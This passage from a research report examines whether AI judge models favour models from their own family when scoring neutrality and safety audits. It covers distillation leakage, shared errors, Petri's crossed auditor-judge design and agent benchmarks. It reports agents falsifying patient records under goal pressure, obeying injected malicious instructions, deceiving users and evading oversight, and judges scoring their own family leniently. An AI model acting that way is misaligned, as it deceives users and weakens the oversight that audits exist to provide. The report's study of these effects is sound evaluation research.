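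The same analysis gave a different result for an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which GPT and Llama 2 models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The average bias toward the model-written passage was 0.595 when the answering model had written it, 0.555 when another model in its family had, and 0.393 when a model from the other family had. That looks like family favoritism, though the effect for models in the same family isn't statistically significant with only four models. Żatuchin points out that a model-written passage also reflects the answers that model tends to give. The answering model may have favored the passage because the content matched its own answers, regardless of style.

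### Shared mistakes

As the tests with answer keys suggested, a judge that gets a question wrong may favor the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it. This would benefit every model with the same misconception, including those in the judge's own family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes. Simply counting agreements wouldn't work, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, but for two models with 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

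CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws an answer according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on questions with five options, by chance they agree on the right option with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.04, a total of 0.40. If they actually agree 0.70 of the time, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, so a high value means that they tend to make the same mistakes.

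The researchers used 8,707 difficult questions, each in a multiple-choice and a free-text version. They measured the similarity between models from the multiple-choice answers, and had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

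The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Much of this comes from accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine. These figures include judges paired with models from their own families, so they don't show how strong the correlation is for unrelated models alone. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

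Shared origins are one reason that models make the same errors, but not always the main one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, two models that both missed a four-option question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should exceed 33%. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. Shared origins mattered more on the second leaderboard, with 349 models, where a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, compared with about 1.4 for accuracy.

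Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, and some clearly overrated weaker models from their own developer most. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it got wrong. In an audit, the judge is often a newer or larger model from the target's own family, and that combination inflates scores. A target stronger than its judge would score too low.

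Among the newest models, sharing a developer may make little difference to how strongly judges' errors correlate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models judge 400 pairs of answers with a known winner. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 among the Gemini judges. It was 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok alone, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model. Among the small open models, sharing a base model went with slightly less correlated errors on one dataset and more correlated errors on another.

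The high correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok is based on only about 32 errors per judge, since these judges were right 92% of the time. If some reference labels are wrong, accurate judges will also be marked wrong together on those pairs. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the pairs were for the open models, the correlation hardly changed.

Models also make similar errors on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that models from different developers become more similar as their accuracy rises. If that trend continues, a judge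 from another company will catch fewer and fewer of the mistakes that a judge from the same family would miss.

### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice is called *distillation*. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether a judge favors its own students. They use "preference leakage" to mean the inflated score a student gets when its teacher is the judge or a model related to the judge.

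Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small Mistral model and a Qwen model on each teacher's answers. They started from versions that had not yet been through instruction training, to avoid traces of other teachers. The teachers then acted as judges, comparing responses from different teachers' students on two sets of chat requests.

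Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The midpoint is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score averages this increase across the two judges. As in a column comparison, a difference in quality between the students can't produce the increase by itself.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores followed the same pattern, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, respectively. The measure captures only differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores could mean that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial or that both favor the same kind of answer.

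Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

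The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, but it was much weaker when the judge was only another model from the teacher's family. The lowest figure may be partly due to the quality of the judges, since an older model that judges less consistently will also show less of any preference it has.

The training method also mattered. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing the training text, the score fell to 5.2%. It was −2.7% when the student saw a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt without being trained on them. When the training data mixed the teacher's text with other data, leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

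Li and colleagues found little sign that judges recognize their students. Judges asked to identify a student's text were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a small classifier told the three teachers' students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the training did leave traces. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, so style is probably part of the cause. However, in a separate test on comparisons labeled by people, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias toward its students, which went from 17.8 to 18.7 points.

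Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, which suggests that it would affect persuasive essays more than questions with one right answer. Students may also inherit their teachers' values along with their writing style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained teacher models on opinion data and then distilled them into students using ordinary test questions. Even distillation on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, passed on the teachers' value preferences. A student could therefore share its teacher's views on contested questions even if its training data never mentioned them.

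A developer's name doesn't reliably show which models are related. In the leakage experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o strongly favored a student built on a French company's model, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, was one of two judges that showed almost no preference. Outsiders often can't trace how models are related because developers rarely publish their training data. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers know of no public connection between the two models. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree through distillation or similar data.

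### Predictions for siblings, students and rivals

The three causes suggest different predictions about which models a judge will favor. The predictions below are inferences from these experiments, because no study has compared all three kinds of target using the same judge.

| Cause | Sibling | Another developer's model trained on the judge's answers | Unrelated rival of similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
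| Familiar wording | Favored where its wording is predictable to the judge | Favored, perhaps as much as a sibling | Favored only where its wording happens to be predictable |
| Shared mistakes | The judge overlooks mistakes it would make too | The same, if the student learned those mistakes | The judge may overlook nearly as many |
| Training overlap | Favored if the two models share a teacher or one taught the other | Favored most | Not favored |

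Rewriting the target's answers in a neutral style should reduce a preference for familiar wording but leave shared mistakes in place. Shared mistakes should also affect the scores of flawed answers only, whereas familiar wording could raise the score of a good answer too. Training overlap is harder to isolate because a student model picks up both the wording and the errors of its teacher. Preference leakage may simply be these two causes operating in a model from another company.

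Shared mistakes are also the hardest cause to detect by comparing judges, because judges that make the same mistake tend to overlook it in the answers they grade. A crossed design that uses only frontier models could therefore miss a large part of the leniency, and detecting that part would require human raters or an answer key.

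## How a sibling judge could change a neutrality score

No published study has isolated how a shared developer changes the result of a neutrality audit. The model below is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the numbers in its examples are invented unless attributed to a named study.

### Two scores and a subtraction

Suppose the judge scores each of the two healthcare essays from 1 to 10 without seeing the other, and the audit subtracts one score from the other. Let q_D and q_R be the scores that the Democratic and Republican essays deserve, and let ℓ be a fixed bonus that the judge gives to any answer by its sibling. Then

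measured gap = (q_D + ℓ) − (q_R + ℓ) = q_D − q_R.

If the essays deserve 8 and 6, a sibling judge that adds a one-point bonus to each gives them 9 and 7, and the gap is still 2. A judge can therefore favor its family and still measure the gap correctly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated a fixed sibling bonus of this kind, and the column comparison by Awuni and colleagues measures the overall lift for a family's answers. Neither result implies that a sibling judge makes its target look more neutral.

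Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items about U.S. policy disputes, sometimes adding a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion, or both. Three judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then subtracted the score for the plain news item from the score for the version with user information, which cancels a judge's bias only if that bias is the same for both answers. They assume that any judge bias is "approximately stable across conditions", although they concede that the scale may be asymmetric. The assumption matters because GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B were both judges and targets, and a Qwen judge scored a sibling Qwen model.

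If the judges differed only by fixed amounts, they would agree on the shifts as well as on the starting positions. The rank correlations between judges were at least 0.91 for the starting positions, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.76 for the shifts when the prompt contained both a description and an opinion. Random error could explain part of the drop, since each shift is the difference between two scores and combines the noise of both.

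The cancellation fails near the top of the scale. If the essays deserve 9 and 7 and the sibling judge adds two points, the first essay can only reach 10 while the second rises to 9, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. With a bonus of three points, both essays get 10 and the gap disappears. Judges often score this high. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), scores averaged about 8.5 out of 10 under ordinary instructions and about 5.5 under strict ones.

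Leniency may also work by overlooking faults instead of adding points. Let F_D and F_R be the points that each essay should lose for its faults, and let k be the share of those faults that the judge overlooks. The score is then 10 − (1 − k)F, and

measured gap = (1 − k)(F_R − F_D).

If the essays should lose 2 and 4 points, a judge that catches every fault gives them 8 and 6. A judge that overlooks half the faults gives them 9 and 8, which halves the gap even though neither score reaches the maximum. This judge applies the same rule to both essays, but the essay with more faults gains more. In their checklist study, Pombal and colleagues measured leniency in roughly this way, as the share of failures that a judge wrongly passes.

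The bonus can also differ by political side. If the judge adds ℓ_D to its sibling's Democratic essays and ℓ_R to its Republican ones, then

measured gap = (q_D − q_R) + (ℓ_D − ℓ_R).

If the Democratic essay deserves an 8 and the Republican essay a 6, a 1.5-point bonus for the Republican essay alone reduces the gap from 2 points to 0.5. The same bonus for the Democratic essay alone raises it to 3.5, so such favoritism can make a sibling look either more or less neutral.

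### One verdict on the pair

In other audits, such as Anthropic's paired test, the judge reads both essays and decides whether the target treated the two sides equally well. The judge does not score each essay separately, so auditors cannot subtract one score from the other.

Suppose a judge rates a pair even-handed when the gap between the essays is smaller than a tolerance w, and the target's neutrality score is the share of pairs rated even-handed. If the judge uses a larger tolerance, w + t, for its sibling, the score rises by the share of pairs whose gap lies between w and w + t. For example, suppose 70 of 100 pairs have a gap below 1 point, 15 have a gap between 1 and 1.5, and 15 have a larger gap. An outside judge with a tolerance of 1 gives the target 70%, while a sibling judge with a tolerance of 1.5 gives it 85%.

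The gain depends on how many pairs lie just above the threshold. If 95 of 100 pairs have a gap below 1 and only one lies between 1 and 1.5, the same leniency raises the score from 95% to 96%. A sibling judge would therefore help a mediocre target more than one already close to even-handed.

This argument assumes that a judge that is lenient toward a target model will also tolerate unequal treatment by that model, which nobody has shown. A judge might overrate both essays and still notice that one is much better than the other.

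Judges also differ greatly in strictness. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four judges rate two articles about each of 1,394 members of government, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. DeepSeek's judge rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. The judges rated articles individually, not in pairs, but differences in strictness this large could easily produce a gap like the one between 70% and 85% without any favoritism.

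A graded verdict on the pair keeps more information than a pass or fail. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat countries in conflict. Its judge scores five kinds of unequal treatment from 0 to 3 and names the country each one favors. If a lenient judge gives a 2 instead of a 3, the average falls even though the pair still counts as unequal. Naming the favored country also makes it possible to check whether the judge scores slants toward one country more leniently than slants toward the other.

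Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can also give different results for the same text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT judges scored the answers in each pair separately, and the scores differed by averages of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, and they often changed their choice. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features to exploit a judge's biases flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

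These results support separate scoring, but they come from judges that had to choose a better answer. In the healthcare pair, a style the judge favors will usually appear in both essays, so it would distort the verdict only if the target used it more for one side. In an audit, separate scoring may also miss a small difference that a direct comparison would reveal, because the judge could give both essays an 8.

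### A shared neutral point

A judge can understate its sibling's lean without any leniency. Some audits score how far an answer leans to one side. If L is the target's position on a political scale and N is the judge's neutral point, then

measured lean = L − N.

Suppose the true center is zero and the target leans 6 units to the left. A judge centered at zero would measure a lean of 6, while a sibling judge whose neutral point is 5 units to the left would measure a lean of 1. A rival company's judge with the same neutral point as the sibling would also measure 1, so who developed the judge matters only to the extent that it predicts the neutral point.

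A judge that shares the target's lean can also make the target look less neutral than it is. If the target leans only 1 unit to the left, a judge with a neutral point 5 units to the left reports a lean of 4 units to the right. The measured lean is smaller than the true lean, L, only when the judge's neutral point lies between 0 and 2L.

An off-center neutral point is a political bias that the judge applies to every model, so it need not show up as favoritism in a crossed design. If the sibling judge reports a lean 5 units lower than the outside judge does, both for its sibling and for an unrelated target, the comparison correctly finds no special treatment, but the reported leans are still wrong. In an audit like that of Fu and colleagues, a constant neutral point N cancels, because (L₁ − N) − (L₀ − N) = L₁ − L₀. The judge can therefore measure accurately how far a target moves even if it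 is wrong about where the target started.

The zero on this scale needs a definition that doesn't come from a language model. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, base one on the approval of people who disagree. They consider only answers that can't gain approval on one side without losing it on the other, and define the neutral answer as the one whose approval is most equal between the two sides. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers about 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, without knowing which model had written them.

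| Model and instruction | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers of four developers' models lean the same way. If a judge's neutral point follows its default answers, a Gemini judge would understate Claude's lean about as much as a Claude judge would, and a Grok judge would come closer to the true figure. But Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, so a judge that is centered on average may still be off-center on a particular issue.

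Nobody has shown that a model's neutral point follows its default answers. GPT's lean almost vanished when the researchers asked it for one paragraph from each side, so a model can write more balanced text than it does by default, and it may recognize balance too. Instructions had less effect on the judges used by Vlahos and colleagues. When they removed the detailed definition of neutrality from their prompt for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings were unchanged. The judges may already have been applying a similar definition, or they may have made little use of the one in the prompt.

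Judges from different developers can share an off-center neutral point that makes targets look more biased than they are. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), judges from three developers placed a deliberately balanced answer to the left of zero, which would exaggerate a left-leaning target's bias. Adding more judges wouldn't correct an error they all share. Outside politics, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging those judges' ratings would reduce random errors but not the judges' shared reliance on length.

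### Probes that the auditor never writes

The judge can only score the conversations it receives. If p_k is the share of probes about topic k and m_k is the lean the judge measures on that topic, the audit reports

average lean = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

Suppose a target leans 6 units on two of ten topics and is balanced on the other eight. An auditor that covers all ten equally finds an average lean of 1.2, but one that writes no probes about those two topics finds zero. Having another judge rescore the saved transcripts can change the m values, but every p stays the same. A perfect judge would therefore still report zero, and agreement among ten judges would not be evidence that the auditor had asked the right questions.

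A sibling auditor might leave such gaps because it shares the target's neutral point. If it chooses each question after reading the target's previous reply, it would see nothing wrong with a slanted answer and wouldn't follow it up. It might also ask only calm, carefully worded questions, which would miss a weakness that Stray and colleagues found using prompts from real Reddit posts. Models' answers earned lower approval when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged.

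The effects of a sibling auditor and a sibling judge might compound each other, and experiments on models that write their own tests give some support to this idea. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate one another's texts into English. An independent scoring program ranked the three translators. On average, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

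Part of the advantage seems to come from avoiding difficult material. When Gemini had to supply a translation along with each Bemba text it wrote, the error score of the translations fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues conclude that models avoid writing what they can't translate well. Another part came from repetitive, model-specific wording. This pattern was strongest in languages the models write poorly, so it may hardly matter in an English audit.

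*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the sources of the advantage more finely. Seven models wrote mathematics tests and then took them. A model's accuracy, divided by the average accuracy of all seven, was 0.103 higher on its own test than on one written by people. Measured separately, errors in the model's answer key added 0.092, its choice of questions 0.025, and its wording 0.021. An auditor writes questions but no answer key, so only the two smaller effects apply. Both studies tested models on their own material rather than a sibling's, and neither involved politics.

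The study by Fu and colleagues shows how a fixed structure can limit the problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the study's 450 policy dilemmas, and the models being evaluated included two others from OpenAI, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. But the researchers chose the topics from established political-science classifications and had GPT-4.1 write 15 dilemmas for each of 30 subtopics, so it couldn't skip a subtopic. Human annotators then checked the dilemmas and could reject bad ones, though they couldn't notice good ones that GPT-4.1 had failed to write.

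### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the audit.

| Explanation | What researchers would change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for the sibling | The judge | The sibling judge gives both answers higher scores, but the gap stays the same |
| Scores at the ceiling | The scoring instructions, to make them stricter | The gap that the sibling judge had hidden reappears |
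| Overlooked faults | The side that the target treats worse | The sibling judge reports a smaller gap in both directions |
| A bonus that depends on the side | The side that the target treats worse | The sibling judge shrinks the gap in one direction and widens it in the other |
| Wider tolerance for unequal pairs | The format, from pair verdicts to separate scores | The sibling judge passes more pairs than outsiders, but its separate scores show the same gap as theirs |
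| Shared neutral point | The target, to include unrelated models | The sibling judge shifts every target's lean by the same amount, as do outside judges with the same neutral point |
| Missing probes | The auditor | The lean appears only in the new conversations, whichever judge scores them |

To test the explanations that involve special treatment of a sibling, the audit also needs an unrelated target, as in any crossed design. The encyclopedia study allows a rough version of that comparison, with Grok judging articles that Grok wrote. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor), and the table shows their average absolute value.

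| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 |
| Mistral | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 |
| Grok | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 |

Grok still rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, so any favoritism wasn't strong enough to reverse its verdict. But it found the smallest difference between the two, 0.095 points below the average of the other three judges. If Claude is excluded because its ratings were far more severe, Grok's difference is 0.043 points below the average of the remaining two. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that Grok may be a lenient or undiscriminating judge. General leniency doesn't explain this well, because Grok found more bias in Wikipedia than Mistral and DeepSeek did.

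The remaining shortfall could come from Grok's leniency toward its own writing or from Grok placing neutral close to where Grokipedia does. Telling these apart would require each judge's ratings broken down by the politicians' ideology, but the published regressions use a single ideology effect for all four judges. The study also has no human ratings to check which judge was most accurate.

A judge might instead be harsher on its sibling than outsiders are, as the Llama judges were on medical checklists. In the raw scores from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own story selections an average of 0.90 points below other models' selections. Grok 4.3 rated its own higher for originality but lower on the other three qualities, so the direction can depend on what the judge is assessing. Neither comparison controls for the quality of the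 selections. *Inside the Unfair Judge* also found that unfavorable cues consistently lowered scores, while most favorable cues did not raise them. If judges respond to a sibling's origin in the same way, a penalty may be easier to trigger than a bonus.

A fixed penalty cancels in the subtraction just as a bonus does, but a judge that tolerated less difference between paired essays would lower its sibling's neutrality score. A sibling judge can also report a larger gap because it is more accurate. Suppose two essays deserve 9 and 7 on a scale that stops at 10. An outside judge that adds two points gives them 10 and 9, while a sibling judge that adds nothing reports the full gap of 2. Human raters from both parties could help show which judge is wrong. If they also see a gap of 2, the outside judge was too generous, and if they see a gap of 1, the sibling judge was too harsh.

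## Safety audits scored by judges from several developers

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it had judges from three developers score the same conversations. The audit looked for misbehavior such as deceiving users or evading oversight, not political slant, but a test of family favoritism in neutrality audits needs the same crossed design. The audit also varied the auditor.

### Petri's 25 combinations of auditor and judge

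Five models served as both auditor and judge: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each auditor held one conversation with each of 14 targets for every one of 111 written scenarios, which gives 555 transcripts per target. All five judges scored every transcript, so each target has 2,775 scores, 111 from each of the 25 pairings of auditor and judge.

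Since the judges read identical transcripts, a difference between their averages for one target can't come from the conversations. Auditors are harder to compare because each one produces different conversations. A lower score may mean that the auditor asked easier questions or that the target happened to behave better that time.

Anthropic published the full breakdown for "misaligned behavior", a catch-all score for anything concerning in a transcript. As a judge, GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did. Its scores for the remaining targets were closer to the other judges' scores, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. The other OpenAI judge, o4-mini, gave lower misalignment scores to all targets, so its low scores for OpenAI models aren't a sign of favoritism. Anthropic describes no similar pattern for the Claude judges.

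One of the three favored targets is GPT-5 itself, so part of the pattern is self-preference. The other two are related OpenAI models. The targets also included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, but Anthropic doesn't list them among the models GPT-5 favored. If GPT-5 wasn't lenient toward them, it was responding to something narrower than a shared developer. Similarly, in the preference-leakage experiment, a judge from an older series by the same developer showed much less bias.

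A bar chart shows the pattern, but the accompanying text gives no estimate of its size. Anthropic reports average misaligned-behavior scores from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring slightly lower, and so better, than GPT-5 at the low end. GPT-5 supplied a fifth of each target's scores, so if it scored OpenAI models 0.05 too low, their averages would fall by 0.01. That could matter only between models with similar scores, and correcting for it here would widen Sonnet 4.5's lead. If GPT-5 were the only judge, the error would be the full 0.05.

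The two Claude judges' scores correlated more strongly than those of any other pair. That isn't evidence of leniency, because two judges can agree on which transcripts are worst whether or not one of them scores models from its own family more favorably. Anthropic had also tuned the judging prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, which may have affected how closely the judges agreed.

### What repeat-scoring noise can hide

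When a judge scored the same transcripts twice in preliminary experiments, its two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Two different judges with identical standards would correlate no more strongly. A correlation of 0.8 between a Claude judge and a GPT judge could therefore mean that they disagree only by chance.

This noise matters less for averages. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across transcripts and a repeat correlation of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is noise, with a standard deviation of √0.2 × 0.3 = 0.13. When two judges each score the same 111 transcripts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.018, or 0.008 over all 555 transcripts. Noise could easily hide a lean of 0.01 in one pairing of auditor and judge, but noise alone is unlikely to make a judge repeatedly lenient toward the same three siblings.

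The true uncertainty is larger than calculated here because all five auditors worked from the same 111 scenarios. If a judge interprets one scenario unusually, it may do so in all five conversations about it.

The auditor comparison is less reliable because differences in skill and instructions could easily outweigh any effect of family. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Claude Sonnet models, which fits the worry that auditors miss problems in models from their own family. But with an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini elicited much more misbehavior than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts.

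### One scorer from each of three developers

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 using Petri 2.0 with 362 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored every transcript. This panel had one scorer from each developer, whereas four of the five judges in the 2025 test came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The published results average the three models' scores. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures when compared with seven other models.

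Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the influence of a judge from the target's own family to a third, but the remaining bias doesn't affect every target equally. The comparison included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20, whose developers had no judge on the panel. Suppose each judge rates its own family's misbehavior 0.06 too low. The average scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would then all be 0.02 too low, which wouldn't change their order relative to one another. Kimi's and Grok's scores wouldn't drop, so both would look 0.02 worse than they should compared with the other models. This bias would be visible in separate results for each judge but not in the average.

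### Agent benchmarks re-scored by outside judges

Several groups that build tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) have checked their results with judges from other developers. Most of these checks appear in appendices where the researchers defend their choice of judge, and the checks differ in what they can detect.

*INFUSE* (2026) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged the same 2,996 agent runs. Compared with the average of the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini rated GPT agents as compromised 1.0 percentage point less often and all other agents 1.5 points more often. Its leniency toward its own family was therefore 2.4 points, calculated before rounding. That is about an eighth of the overall compromise rate, which ranged from 18.4% to 19.5% depending on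 the judge.

In *VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory in models that process audio, a Gemini judge and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11,978 answers from 15 models. The Gemini judge scored Gemini models 0.13 points lower than Luna did and other models 1.00 point lower, a relative advantage for Gemini models of 0.88 points before rounding. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999. But the three strongest models were within 0.9 points of one another, so even this small advantage could affect their order.

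*GAUGE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks for simulated users, found a much larger effect. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the same comparison gave 0.67 points. Because each comparison uses only two judges, part of the gap may come from the GPT judge underrating Claude agents.

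*GAUGE* describes the measure as scale-invariant, but it removes only a constant difference in harshness between judges. Suppose GPT-5.5 gives a strong Claude agent 5 and a weaker outside agent 4, while Opus gives them 6 and 4 because it spreads its scores more widely. The measure would show a one-point family effect even if Opus applied the same wider scale to every agent. The two judges' rankings still correlated at 0.92, the same figure the researchers got when they re-scored transcripts to test the ranking's stability.

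Other results show no clear sign that judges favor models from their own family. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 59.5%, and two Claude models also finished ahead of GPT-5.5, the best OpenAI agent at 52.5%. The OpenAI agents' scores could still be higher than an outside judge would have given them. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second when judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, third when judged by GPT-5.4 and fifth when judged by its sibling Claude Opus 4.6. The top models were close enough that a modest difference in strictness could account for this.

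*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had a stronger reference, since a program could calculate the correct scores. GPT-5.4 overrated its own tool calls by only 0.012 on average, within the range of −0.024 to 0.034 for the four other models it judged. But that average combines four metrics with errors of −0.026, −0.019, 0.172 and −0.077, so the large overrating on one metric is mostly offset by underrating on the other three. The researchers say they can't rule out self-preference in judgments of whether the tool calls came in the right sequence.

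Checking whether a second judge produces the same ranking can miss favoritism when every system runs on the same model. In *User as Code*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 re-score 7,700 answers from different memory systems, and the ranking stayed the same. But every system in the main comparison ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so a judge that favored Gemini would have raised all their scores and left the order unchanged.

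### A sibling judge that was harsher

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) evaluated an agent that answers customers' technical questions. Three judges from other model families and one from the agent's own family separately checked 1,121 of its factual claims against a human engineer's reply, which didn't address most of them. By majority vote, the outside judges marked 245 claims correct and 57 incorrect, an accuracy of 81% on the claims they could check. The same-family judge marked 279 correct and 164 incorrect, an accuracy of 63%.

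Part of the difference may come from comparing one judge with a majority. The panel counts a claim as incorrect only if at least two judges see a contradiction, and the outside judges disagreed most about contradictions. They were unanimous on only 39% of the claims they labeled incorrect.

The sibling also chose the agent's answer over the engineer's less often than the panel did. But when comparing the agent's answers from before and after a documentation fix, it chose the later one in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 25 for the panel. This comparison resembles an even-handedness test, since both answers come from the same target and a general preference for its family would favor both equally.

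### Models that judge their own misconduct

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under pressure to meet a performance goal that they could reach by breaking rules, for example by falsifying patient records. Four models scored the runs from 0 to 5, where 3 or more counted as misaligned. These four were also among the agents tested, so the researchers could compare the score each judge gave its own runs with the median score from the other three.

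| Judge | Own runs it called misaligned | Own runs the others called misaligned | Its difference from the others on other models' runs | Leniency specific to its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | 3.6 points stricter | 7.4 points |
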